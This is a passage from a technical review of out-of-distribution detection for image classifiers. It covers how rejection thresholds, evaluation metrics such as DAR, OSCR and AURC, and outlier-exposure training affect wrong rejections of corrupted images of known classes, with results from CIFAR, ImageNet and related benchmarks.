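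| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled corrupted images accepted | 600 of 750 | 500 of 750 |
| Mislabelled corrupted images accepted | 100 of 250 | 50 of 250 |
| Unknown objects rejected | 700 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 |
| DAR on corrupted images | 75% | 70% |
| DAR on unknown classes | 70% | 82% |
| Mean DAR | 72.5% | 76% |
| Wrong rejections | 150 of 750 (20%) | 250 of 750 (33%) |

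With the looser threshold, the system handles 750 corrupted images correctly: it accepts 600 with the right label and rejects 150 that it would have mislabelled. With the stricter threshold, it accepts 500 with the right label and rejects 200 that it would have mislabelled, so the total falls to 700. DAR falls by 5 points on corrupted images but rises by 12 points on unknown classes, so mean DAR rises by 3.5 points, even though wrong rejections rise from 20% to 33%.

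Mean DAR ranks the stricter threshold higher only because it gives corrupted images and unknown objects equal weight, though that threshold might still be the better choice. If one image in ten showed an unknown object, the system would handle 74.5% of images properly with the looser threshold and 71.2% with the stricter one. The two thresholds perform equally well when about 29% of images show unknown objects. DAR also counts a wrong rejection, a wrong label and an accepted unknown object as equally bad, although their consequences are rarely equally serious.

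Equal weights can even reward a useless system. Rejecting every image in the example would give a DAR of 25% on corrupted images and 100% on unknown classes, for a mean of 62.5%. Accepting every image would give a mean of only 37.5%.

### How much the threshold matters

Spratling tested his networks with two thresholds, which accepted either 95% or 99% of the clean images that each network labelled correctly. These are the results for the standard CIFAR-10 network:

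| DAR | 95% accepted | 99% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 93.2% | 94.7% |
| Corrupted images | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Novel classes | 74.6% | 39.0% |

Loosening the threshold to accept another 4% of correctly classified clean images raised the share of unknown objects accepted from 25% to 61%. It also lowered DAR on corrupted images by 2 points, even though a looser threshold cannot add wrong rejections. The change must have admitted more mislabelled corrupted images than correctly labelled ones.

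The effect depends on how accurate the network is. A network trained with the PixMix method labelled 88% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 75% for the standard network. For the PixMix network, the looser threshold raised DAR on corrupted images from 85.4% to 89.0%.

DAR and accuracy alone don't show how many wrong rejections there were. With the stricter threshold, the standard network mishandled 19.1% of corrupted images. If all of those errors were wrong rejections, it rejected about 26% of the corrupted images that it would have labelled correctly. That share would be zero if the errors were all accepted images with wrong labels. The true share is probably between these limits.

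Spratling considers the benchmark's results consistent across the two thresholds because the trade-offs and the ranking of training methods stay similar. The best two of his five CIFAR-10 networks kept their places, but the standard network fell from third to a near-tie for last, so comparisons between mid-ranked methods may depend on the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues report a real case like the invented one. They tested Swin-B, a transformer network trained on ImageNet, using MSP and thresholds that accepted 99% or 95% of correctly classified training images. Moving from the 99% threshold to the stricter 95% one cut the mean error over eight datasets from 25.9% to 23.1%. On the four unknown datasets, the average share of accepted images fell from 30% to 16%. On ImageNet-C, however, the error rose from 23.3% to 42.2%. Because a stricter threshold can add errors on known images only through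 wrong rejections, the wrong rejection rate for corrupted images rose by at least 18.9 percentage points, an increase that the mean error hides.

For MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, the same change reduced the mean error from 45.2% to 27.4% and the error on ImageNet-C from 33.4% to 24.2%. A stricter threshold therefore does not always increase the total error on corrupted images, although it can't reduce wrong rejections.

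The error on corrupted images can also mislead on its own, because a score that rejects few images of any kind will rarely reject a corrupted one by mistake. Of the nine scores that Zhu and colleagues tried on Swin-B with the 95% threshold, GradNorm had the lowest error on ImageNet-C, at 32.0%, but it also accepted an average of 91% of the images in the four unknown datasets.

### Curves over many thresholds

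A curve avoids tying the comparison to one threshold. Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced a suitable one, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), adapting it from a curve used in face recognition. Its vertical axis is the correct classification rate (CCR), the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The horizontal axis is the share of unknown images that it accepts:

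$$\text{CCR}(t) = \frac{\text{known images with the right label and a score of at least } t}{\text{all known images}},$$

$$\text{FPR}(t) = \frac{\text{unknown images with a score of at least } t}{\text{all unknown images}}.$$

In the invented example, the looser threshold gives a CCR of 60% at an FPR of 30%, and the stricter one gives 50% at 18%. At the lowest possible threshold the system accepts everything, and CCR equals ordinary accuracy, here 75%. The share of wrong rejections at any other point follows directly:

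$$w(t) = 1 - \frac{\text{CCR}(t)}{\text{accuracy with no rejection}}.$$

For the looser threshold this is 1 − 60/75, or 20%. To study corruption, an evaluator can draw one curve for clean images and another for corrupted ones, using the same classifier and the same unknown images. Points with the same FPR on the two curves then share a threshold, so the evaluator can directly compare wrong rejections of clean and corrupted images.

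Many applications can tolerate only very few accepted unknown objects, so *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) recommends a logarithmic horizontal axis, which spreads out the low end. The curve can't reach that end when many unknown images have a probability that the computer stores as exactly 1, because no threshold can reject them while accepting the known images that also score 1.

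Rounding can affect other results too. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) measured how well MSP separated right labels from wrong ones for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers and 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers. The network was the same, but the 32-bit calculation rounded many high probabilities to 1 and lost their order.

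Researchers often summarize the OSCR curve by the area under it. *GHOST* (2025) reports this area but warns that it shares many of AUROC's problems, because it combines all possible thresholds while a real system uses only one. *SmoothOperator* (2026) reports both the area and the CCR at an FPR of 5%. This CCR is easier to relate to a system in use, but engineers need a sample of unknown objects to find the threshold that gives a 5% FPR.

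Risk-coverage curves instead show how reliable the labels that the system returns are. Coverage is the share of images that it accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images with a wrong label. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower risk if mislabelled images tend to get low scores. For the corrupted images in the example, the looser threshold gives 70% coverage and 14% risk (100 of 700 accepted images), while the stricter one gives 55% coverage and 9% risk.

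Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under this curve (AURC) as the main measure; lower values are better. They object to measuring only how well a score finds the classifier's mistakes, because some detection methods change the classifier. A method that made the classifier worse could get a good result by producing many mistakes that are easy to find. AURC counts both the mistakes and the failure to find them.

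They found a milder version of this problem when comparing two methods on clean images. ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to estimate confidence, had the better AUROC for detecting mistakes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The other method, which averaged 50 predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, made fewer classification mistakes, and its AURC on CIFAR-100 was 0.067, compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

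Jaeger and colleagues also tested the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, MSP had an AURC of 0.069 on corrupted images and the Mahalanobis score had 0.083. The order reversed when the unknown classes came from CIFAR-10, with 0.238 for MSP and 0.219 for Mahalanobis, so testing only one kind of shift would have made one score look clearly better.

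The AURC for unknown classes depends on how many unknown images the test includes, since every accepted one counts as a mistake. In the example, the looser threshold accepts 700 corrupted images and 300 unknown objects. The errors are the 300 unknown objects and 100 misclassified corrupted images, so the risk is 40%. If the test had 100 unknown objects instead of 1,000, the risk would be about 18%. Jaeger and colleagues also remove misclassified known images when they test unknown classes, to keep the focus on the unknown objects. This is reasonable for that purpose, but the result then leaves out some of the errors the system would make.

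Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticise AURC for giving too much weight to mistakes with high confidence. The cause is the denominator. Risk divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of accepted images, which is very small at strict thresholds. They propose dividing by the number of all images instead:

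$$\text{generalised risk}(t) = \frac{\text{accepted images with a wrong label}}{\text{all images}}.$$

Suppose a system ranks ten images by confidence and mislabels one. If the mistake ranks fifth, the risk is 0 while the system accepts up to four images, then 1/5, 1/6 and so on down to 1/10. The average over the ten steps is 0.085. If the mistake ranks first, the risk falls from 1 to 1/10, and the average is 0.293, about 3.5 times as high. With generalised risk, the two averages are 0.06 and 0.10. A more confident mistake still raises the average more, but the increase shrinks by the same amount with each lower rank.

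Using the area under this second curve (AUGRC) changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues examined. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses both areas and reports groups of statistically indistinguishable methods instead of a single best method. Neither area isolates wrong rejections, because coverage falls by the same amount whether the system rejects a correct label or an incorrect one.

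### What to report

Corruptions differ too much for one average to describe them. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) measures how well a detector separates clean images from corrupted ones. In one set of results, the AUROC averaged over severities was 58% for brightness changes and 84% for contrast changes. At the highest severity, it was lower for brightness (54%) but higher for contrast (88%). This detector was designed to find corruption, but a classifier's confidence score could vary just as much.

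An average could hide this variation. Suppose that, of the 1,000 corrupted images in the invented example, 500 have altered brightness and 500 have noise, and the classifier would label 375 of each correctly. If the system rejects 25 of those 375 brightness images and 125 of those 375 noise images, the rates of wrong rejection are 7% and 33%, but the overall rate is still 20%.

A study of both errors should therefore report at least the following:

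1. **The rule for accepting images.** The authors should state whether the system should accept every corrupted image, only those it labels correctly, or only those that still support the task.
2. **One fixed threshold.** They should set it on clean images that they use for neither training nor testing, then keep the classifier, the score and all settings the same for every test set. Results for both 95% and 99% acceptance of correctly classified clean images would show how much the choice matters.
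3. **Wrong rejections by corruption type and severity.** For ImageNet-C this means 75 rates, which fit in a table of 15 rows and five columns. Clean images need a rate as well, for comparison.
4. **Accuracy without rejection, and accepted mislabelled images, for the same 75 conditions.** If heavy noise leaves only 100 of 1,000 images with a correct label, rejecting 80 of those 100 is a wrong-rejection rate of 80%. It may also be sensible, since most labels under that noise are wrong.
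5. **The share of unknown images accepted, for each unknown dataset.** Pooling lets the largest dataset decide the result.
6. **The weights behind any average.** Readers can then recalculate it for a setting where unknown objects are rarer or wrong rejections cost more.

The OSCR curves for clean and corrupted images are also useful because they show whether a different threshold would change the conclusion. Most of these numbers require no further experiments. A program that computes DAR already records the true class, predicted label and decision for every image, so the authors only have to publish the separate counts.

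## Why do detectors of unfamiliar inputs reject corrupted images?

Most detectors compute their scores from an ordinary classifier trained only on clean, labelled images of known classes. Nothing in that training makes a car in snow, which belongs to a known class, score higher than a tractor, which belongs to an unknown one. Corruption changes the overall look of an image and the features and logits that the classifier computes from it, and any of these changes can lower the score of a known object.

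### How corruption lowers a score

Corruption usually weakens the match between an image's features and its class, which lowers the top logit. Suppose blur halves every feature of the clean car in the invented example, and the offsets b are zero. The logits fall from (6, 1, 0) to (3, 0.5, 0), so the label is still "car". MSP drops from 0.99 to 0.88, while the energy score drops by about half, from 6.01 to 3.12. The energy score is more sensitive to this kind of corruption because it depends on the scale of the logits.

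Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give a real example. A ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an ostrich correctly with a confidence of about 100%, and the photograph outscored more than 99% of their images of unknown classes. They then zoomed in on the bird. The label stayed correct and the confidence fell only to 98%, but some scores changed a great deal:

| Score | Unknown-class images that the zoomed ostrich outscored |
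|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

ViM and ReAct both modify the energy score. ViM subtracts a penalty if the features lie outside the main directions in which training features vary, and ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the energy. The ostrich example shows that a detector's score for an image can move much closer to rejection while the classifier's confidence in the right label stays near 100%, though one image can't show how often this happens.

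Scores that measure distance in feature space, such as the Mahalanobis score, have a further weakness. If corruption moves the features by a vector d, the logit for class c changes by

$$\Delta z_c = w_c^{\top} d.$$

When an image's features move without changing any logit, the label, MSP and energy score stay the same, but the distance from the training images can still grow. A ResNet-50 computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so the features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit.

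*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much irrelevant directions hurt the Mahalanobis score. In four ImageNet networks, keeping only the directions that best separated known images from a particular set of unknown ones raised AUROC by an average of more than 10 percentage points. Engineers couldn't use this method in practice, because choosing the directions requires examples of the unknown objects, and the best directions for one unknown dataset made detection worse on others. The known images in this experiment were clean, but a distance that includes irrelevant directions will also penalise corruption along them.

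Detectors can also respond to contrast, texture and sharpness, whatever the object. In *ImageNet-OOD*, William Yang and colleagues tested for this using five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. Because these networks had learned no classes, a sound detector should do no better than chance. Seven common detectors performed at about chance on new classes, but they tended to flag heavily blurred images as unfamiliar and to treat heavily noisy ones as more familiar than clean photographs. Corruption can therefore affect a detector's scores even when the network is untrained, though it doesn't always make rejection more likely.

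### Uncertainty, distance and novelty

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing. A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) means the network is uncertain which known label to assign, and a large Mahalanobis distance means the image's features are unusual. Neither means the image shows a new class, and in their view no adjustment to the scoring formula can fix this.

The mismatch can make detectors accept unknown classes as well as reject corrupted images of known ones. A ResNet-18 trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes. However, its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, since it had not been trained to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 54%. MSP and similar scores also failed on one category of texture photographs, striped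 patterns, which ImageNet classifiers labelled about as confidently as known objects.

Many ordinary, uncorrupted ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so more than one label is reasonable. The networks had low confidence in their predictions for these pictures, and the AUROC for separating them from unknown classes was only about 60%. Similarly, snow can make "bus" a more plausible label for a picture of a car, even though the object is still a car.

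Li and colleagues also point out that designers try to make networks insensitive to changes in appearance, which makes the networks' predictions a poor tool for flagging such changes. If designers fully succeeded, snow would not change the prediction, and a detector that used only the prediction would give the same result for a snowy image of a car as for a clean one. When such a detector wrongly rejects the snowy image, it is partly because the classifier is still sensitive to snow.

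The argument explains why the errors occur, but not how common they are. MSP works as well as it does because label uncertainty and novelty often occur together. Li and colleagues call some of the remaining error irreducible because even a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and unknown images could not remove it, but a more flexible classifier might find differences that the linear one missed. Label uncertainty is also a legitimate reason to reject an image if the system should accept only images that it labels correctly. The criticism that MSP measures the wrong thing is strongest when the only aim is to find new classes.

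### Handwritten digits and house numbers

The most striking evidence comes from the DIGITS benchmark of Yang and colleagues. They trained LeNet-5, a small early neural network, on MNIST. The "near" unknown images were letters (notMNIST) and clothes (FashionMNIST), which have plain backgrounds like MNIST's. The "far" ones were textures, objects and scenes. In the classic test, detectors were supposed to accept only more MNIST digits. In the full-spectrum test, they were also supposed to accept house numbers from SVHN and digits from USPS.

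| AUROC | Near unknown, classic | Near unknown, full-spectrum | Far unknown, classic | Far unknown, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 96.1% | 36.1% | 98.8% | 54.9% |
| Energy | 99.5% | 31.6% | 99.8% | 54.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 95.9% | 69.8% | 99.4% | 67.5% |

An AUROC of 31.6% is much worse than guessing. MNIST supplies 22% of the images to accept. If its AUROC stayed at 99.5%, the pooling formula gives an AUROC of about 12% for the shifted digits, which means that a letter or a piece of clothing scored higher than a house number or USPS digit in roughly seven of every eight comparisons. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of all the digits also accepted 99.98% of the near unknown images.

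Yang and colleagues suspected that detectors did well in the classic test by detecting style. To check, they built a score from only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, taken across the image. These numbers contain almost no information about shapes. They fitted a probability model to the numbers for the training images and scored each test image by its probability under that model. This style score reached an AUROC of 99.8% on near unknown images and almost 100% on far ones, better than every detector in the comparison. Their own detector, SEM, corrects for the style score.

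This shows that a detector could solve the classic test without recognising any digits. The energy score's collapse in the full-spectrum test is what we would expect if it relied heavily on style, though neither result proves that it does.

SVHN is nevertheless an extreme case of "shifted MNIST". MNIST digits are pale handwritten strokes on a black background, whereas SVHN contains colour photographs of printed house numbers, with varied backgrounds and often parts of neighbouring digits. Blur or snow changes an image far less. A small network trained only on MNIST probably misreads many SVHN digits, and it should reject those under the correct-label criterion. The experiment is strong evidence that the classic test was too easy, but its results are a poor estimate of how often a detector would reject a slightly noisy digit.

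### Objects and chest X-rays

The OBJECTS benchmark tests corruption more directly. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 should accept the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, plus 10,000 ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. It should reject images of similar but unknown classes, which come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The AUROC for separating these two groups was 71.6% for MSP, 65.9% for energy and 72.5% for Mahalanobis.

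For comparison, Mondal and colleagues report 88.0%, 87.6% and 84.2% for the same three scores in a standard test with the same near unknown datasets. They used different ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, so the comparison is approximate. The scores fall by about 12 to 22 points, which is serious but far less than on DIGITS. Yang and colleagues suggest that complex photographs force a network to learn more about the objects themselves.

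OBJECTS also includes corrupted images of unknown classes, from CIFAR-100-C. With energy, the AUROC was 63.9% for clean CIFAR-100 images and 68.4% for corrupted ones, and with MSP it rose from 70.2% to 74.1%. Corruption seems to lower the energy and MSP scores whether the class is known or unknown. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC fell from 72.1% to 68.1%, so corruption doesn't affect every score this way.

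Results on the chest X-ray benchmark were as poor as those on DIGITS. When the system had to accept X-rays from other sources and reject CT scans, the energy score's AUROC was 13%, meaning that the X-rays usually received more anomalous scores than the CT scans. The AUROC for Mahalanobis was 81%.

### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

Small images and small networks could exaggerate the problem, so the larger benchmarks in *OpenOOD v1.5* are an important check. They add three kinds of shifted images to the clean ImageNet test set: corrupted images (ImageNet-C), art and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2). Two of the five unknown datasets count as near because detectors performed worse on them. *OpenOOD v1.5* concluded that this full-spectrum setting was a significant challenge for every current approach.

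Later results support them. The table compares standard results from Mondal and colleagues with full-spectrum results from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* for OpenOOD's ResNet-50. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and ASH removes many of the smaller features before computing the energy score.

| AUROC | Near unknown, standard | Near unknown, full-spectrum | All unknown, standard | All unknown, full-spectrum |
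|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 81.6% | 67.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 56.6% | 84.0% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 46.0% | 66.7% | 58.6% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 51.8% | 82.6% | 66.3% |
| ViM | 72.1% | 52.5% | 84.4% | 69.1% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 60.5% | 88.7% | 76.3% |

Every score does worse in the full-spectrum test, and their ranking changes. Energy beats MSP by 2.5 points in the standard test but trails it by a point in the full-spectrum one. On ImageNet-200, a benchmark with 200 of the 1,000 classes, the energy score's average fell further, from 87.5% to 59.0%. This may be partly because the 200 classes are exactly those in ImageNet-R, so renditions probably make up a larger share of the images to accept.

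These averages combine corrupted images with artistic renditions, which can mislead. Mondal and colleagues measured how well each detector separates each kind of shifted image from clean images. An AUROC near 50% is best for a system that should accept both shifted and clean images. Energy had an AUROC of 83% for corrupted images and 87% for renditions, while GradNorm had 80% and 70%. GradNorm separates corrupted images from clean ones almost as strongly as energy does, so its smaller loss in the full-spectrum test appears to come mainly from accepting renditions more readily.

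In the same results, 19 of the 21 detectors separated corrupted images from clean ones better than they separated near unknown classes from clean ones. The gap was 14 points for KNN (85% against 71%) and less than 3 points for MSP (79% against 76%).

### New classes without a new style

Unknown classes usually come from a different dataset, so even these comparisons may overstate how well detectors recognise new classes. William Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to reduce this problem. It contains 31,807 images of 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from. Its images went through the same collection process as ImageNet's, so the two sets should look alike except for the objects.

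The researchers also removed classes that only seemed new. "Violin" and "viola", for instance, are separate labels, but people often can't tell them apart in a photograph. They excluded broader and narrower versions of known classes. They also excluded all living things, because ImageNet's hierarchy handles animals inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours choosing the final classes by hand and another six hours checking images.

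On ImageNet-OOD, newer scores lost most of their advantage over MSP. When the known images were clean and the unknown ones came from OpenImage-O, an older dataset, a version of ASH beat MSP by 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD it was 0.3 points worse than MSP, and none of the eight alternatives beat MSP by as much as a point. So some of the apparent progress may have come from detecting differences between datasets.

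The most direct experiment on wrong rejections compares corrupted images of known classes with clean images of new classes. The numbers below are averages over 13 convolutional networks. In the last column, the system should accept a corrupted image only if the classifier labels it correctly.

| AUROC against ImageNet-OOD | Clean known images | All corrupted known images | Corrupted images, accept only correct labels |
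|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 80.8% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 51.9% |

The energy score performs close to chance at distinguishing corrupted images of known classes from clean images of unknown classes. KNN gives the image of the unknown class the higher score in about 60% of comparisons. Lowering the threshold to accept more corrupted images would therefore accept images of unknown classes at least as quickly.

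MSP does much better in the last column because it tends to give misclassified images low scores. Many of the rejections that count against it in the middle column are therefore correct by the stricter criterion. But the 80.8% doesn't measure how well MSP separates correctly classified corrupted images from new classes, because the images to reject include both new classes and misclassified images. KNN stays close to chance even by this criterion, so misclassification doesn't explain its poor results.

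William Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. They also tried to compare equal amounts of each, using renditions of known classes instead of corrupted images. They measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet neighbour with a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than new classes.

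### The Sorites study

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the search for a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say how many grains must be removed from a heap before it stops being one. For example, "African bush elephant" may be a new label for a classifier whose labels include "African elephant", though it is hardly a new kind of object. They therefore graded images by degree of shift.

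Researchers measured semantic and covariate shift separately using CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared feature space. They wrote captions that combined objects with styles, then learned a rotation of the space that put information about the object in one half of the features and style in the other. An image's semantic shift was its distance to its near neighbours in ImageNet in the object half, and its covariate shift was its distance to near neighbours in the style half. They divided ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift, making 64 groups, and tested how well detectors with a ResNet-50 separated each group from clean ImageNet images.

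Their measure of sensitivity is the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, for each additional level of shift:

| Score | Sensitivity to semantic shift | Sensitivity to covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.59 | 1.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 1.98 |
| KNN | 6.64 | 2.18 |
| ASH | 5.56 | 1.73 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.83 |

For most scores, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest semantic level to the highest. It barely changed for the exceptions, GradNorm and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features before scoring. The covariate column does not show the direction of the effect, but for every score in the table except RankFeat, a larger change of style made the images harder to detect, perhaps because the network extracted less information about the object.

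ImageNet-21K contains few drastic style changes, so Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, including papercut and stained glass. In these images, larger style shifts made detection easier for several scores, including MSP, KNN and Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis score became slightly more sensitive to style (2.91) than to content (2.71). The researchers suggest that detectors treat an extreme style as unfamiliar in itself because it is so conspicuous.

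Much of the disagreement with *ImageNet-OOD* comes from the design of the tests. Long and colleagues count every graded group as images to reject, and include no corrupted images of known classes to accept. Their results therefore show whether a change of style makes other images easier or harder to reject, but don't directly measure wrong rejections. Their two scales also have no common unit. A step in semantic distance could be a much bigger change than a step in covariate distance, so a larger number in the first column doesn't establish that content matters more in general. The distance matching in *ImageNet-OOD* has a similar weakness, because another network's features determine which shifts count as equal.

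Long and colleagues' strongest result is that detection improves greatly as new classes become more different from the known ones, but a detector can show this improvement and still often wrongly reject corrupted images of known classes. Mondal and colleagues found that the energy score separated near unknown classes from clean ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 76%, compared with 83% for corrupted images of known classes and 89% for far unknown classes. A detector with these scores can reject most images of strange textures and still reject a car, a known class, in heavy snow before it rejects a clear photograph of a tractor, an unknown class.

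## Does training a model to doubt unknown classes harm it on corrupted ones?

Engineers can also train a classifier on images from outside its known classes and penalise confident predictions on them. This usually makes unknown classes much easier to detect. In several experiments, however, it lowered accuracy on corrupted images of known classes, in one case by 15 percentage points. In other experiments it made almost no difference.

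### Two training losses

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018. Engineers collect a set of outliers, which are images of objects outside the known classes, and train the network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(c \mid \tilde{x})\Big].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label y a high probability. The second term applies an outlier loss, weighted by λ, to each outlier x̃. The outlier loss is lowest, at log K, when the network gives all K known classes the same probability.

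In the invented example, the model gave the tractor probabilities of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03 for car, bus and bicycle. Its outlier loss is 2.24, while the minimum for three classes is 1.10. Training on the tractor lowers its logit for car and raises the other two until all three are equal. This is meant to make the model uncertain about unknown objects that were not among the outliers as well.

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant for the energy score. It replaces the outlier term with two penalties:

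$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\; s_{\text{energy}}(\tilde{x}) - b)^2\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\max(0,\; a - s_{\text{energy}}(x))^2\big].$$

With the typical settings a = 25 and b = 7, training penalizes the network if a known image scores below 25 or an outlier scores above 7.

Training with the energy loss makes a network more uncertain between classes, although the loss itself doesn't require this. Subtracting 10 from all of the tractor's logits would lower its energy score by 10 and leave its probabilities unchanged. But Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Best of Both Worlds* that gradient descent lowers each logit in proportion to its probability. For the tractor, 93% of the decrease falls on the logit for car, so that logit drops towards the other two and the probabilities even out.

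### How doubt spreads

Training changes the weights of the network, and every image passes through the same weights. The final layer shows the effect most simply. If only that layer changes, one training step of size η on an outlier x̃ changes the logits of any other image x by

$$\Delta z_c(x) = -\eta\lambda\,\Big(p(c \mid \tilde{x}) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\Big(h(\tilde{x})^{\top}h(x) + 1\Big).$$

The first bracket is positive for the classes that the network favours for the outlier, so their logits fall. The second bracket is larger when the two images have similar features. It is always positive in a standard ResNet because the features are never negative, so a training step on the tractor image lowers the car logit at least slightly on every image.

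For clean cars, the labelled training images raise the logit again. A car in snow benefits only as far as its features resemble those of a clean car. If snow has made them more like the outliers' features, the outliers can lower the logit more than the labelled images raise it.

The snowy car had logits of (2.5, 1.2, 0.8) and an MSP of 0.69. Suppose outlier training lowers the first logit by 0.5 and raises the others by 0.25. The label is still "car", but the MSP falls to 0.51. If the change is twice as large, the logits become (1.5, 1.7, 1.3) and the label changes to "bus". In this example, confidence falls before the label changes, so a system could wrongly reject the snowy car before its accuracy falls.

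Zhang and colleagues measured how much confidence networks lost on corrupted images after training with the energy loss. They used entropy, which is 0 when a network is certain and 2.30 when it gives ten classes equal probabilities. For CIFAR-10, the average entropy rose from 0.11 to 1.05 with one set of outliers but only to 0.14 with another, so the effect depends heavily on which outliers are used.

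### The "sensitive-robust dilemma"

Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem, which they call the sensitive-robust dilemma. It gives a lower bound on a network's error on corrupted images:

$$G_{\text{corrupted}} \;\geq\; C \;-\; \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\Big[\sqrt{L_{\text{out}} - \log K}\,\Big] \;-\; 2d.$$

- G is the average cross-entropy on corrupted images.
- L_out is the outlier loss on the unknown images that the network meets in use. Subtracting log K, its minimum, leaves 0 when the network gives all classes equal probabilities.
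- d measures how differently networks of the chosen design can treat the two kinds of image. It takes the pair of networks whose predictions differ most on corrupted images compared with unknown ones, and is the gap between those two amounts of disagreement.
- C is a constant that depends on the data and the network design, but not on how engineers train the network.

The proof starts from the fact that a low outlier loss means predictions on unknown images are almost uniform. If d is small, predictions on corrupted images must be almost uniform too. Corrupted images still have a definite correct label, so almost uniform predictions give a high cross-entropy. The lower bound on this cross-entropy rises as the outlier loss falls.

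The bound is weak, however. When every corrupted image has one certain label, the proof gives C = 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes, provided that the network design can produce uniform predictions. The bound reaches this value only if the network is completely uncertain about unknown images and d is 0. Even then, a network could have a cross-entropy of 0.8 and label every image correctly, by giving the correct class a probability of 45% and spreading the other 55% evenly over the other nine. C is below 1 for any number of classes, so the bound alone can never prove that a network mislabels even one image. The bound is more relevant to wrong rejections, since a threshold set on clean images could well reject a prediction with 45% confidence.

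The bound also quickly becomes uninformative. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the bound rules nothing out once it falls to zero. With ten classes, this happens if the outlier loss is 0.32 above its minimum or if d reaches 0.4. If networks of a given design can easily distinguish corrupted images from unknown objects, two of them could agree on every unknown image but give conflicting labels to every corrupted one. Then d would be close to 1 and the bound would be about −1.2.

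Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice because some unknown objects look very similar to known ones. They show examples but don't estimate d. Because d compares the two collections as a whole, a few lookalikes are not enough to make it small. Outlier training could do harm in the way the theorem describes, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Results on CIFAR

Zhang and colleagues trained a large Wide ResNet normally, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs with outliers. They measured its accuracy on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise, and its FPR95 on six datasets of unknown classes. The table also includes their results for ImageNet-200, where they used a ResNet-18. They call outlier exposure "Entropy".

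| Known classes | Training | Outliers | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | none | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | entropy | ImageNet-RC | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | energy | ImageNet-RC | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | entropy | TIN-597 | 95.9% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | energy | TIN-597 | 95.4% | 83.7% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | none | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
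| CIFAR-100 | entropy | ImageNet-RC | 80.2% | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | energy | ImageNet-RC | 80.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | standard | none | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
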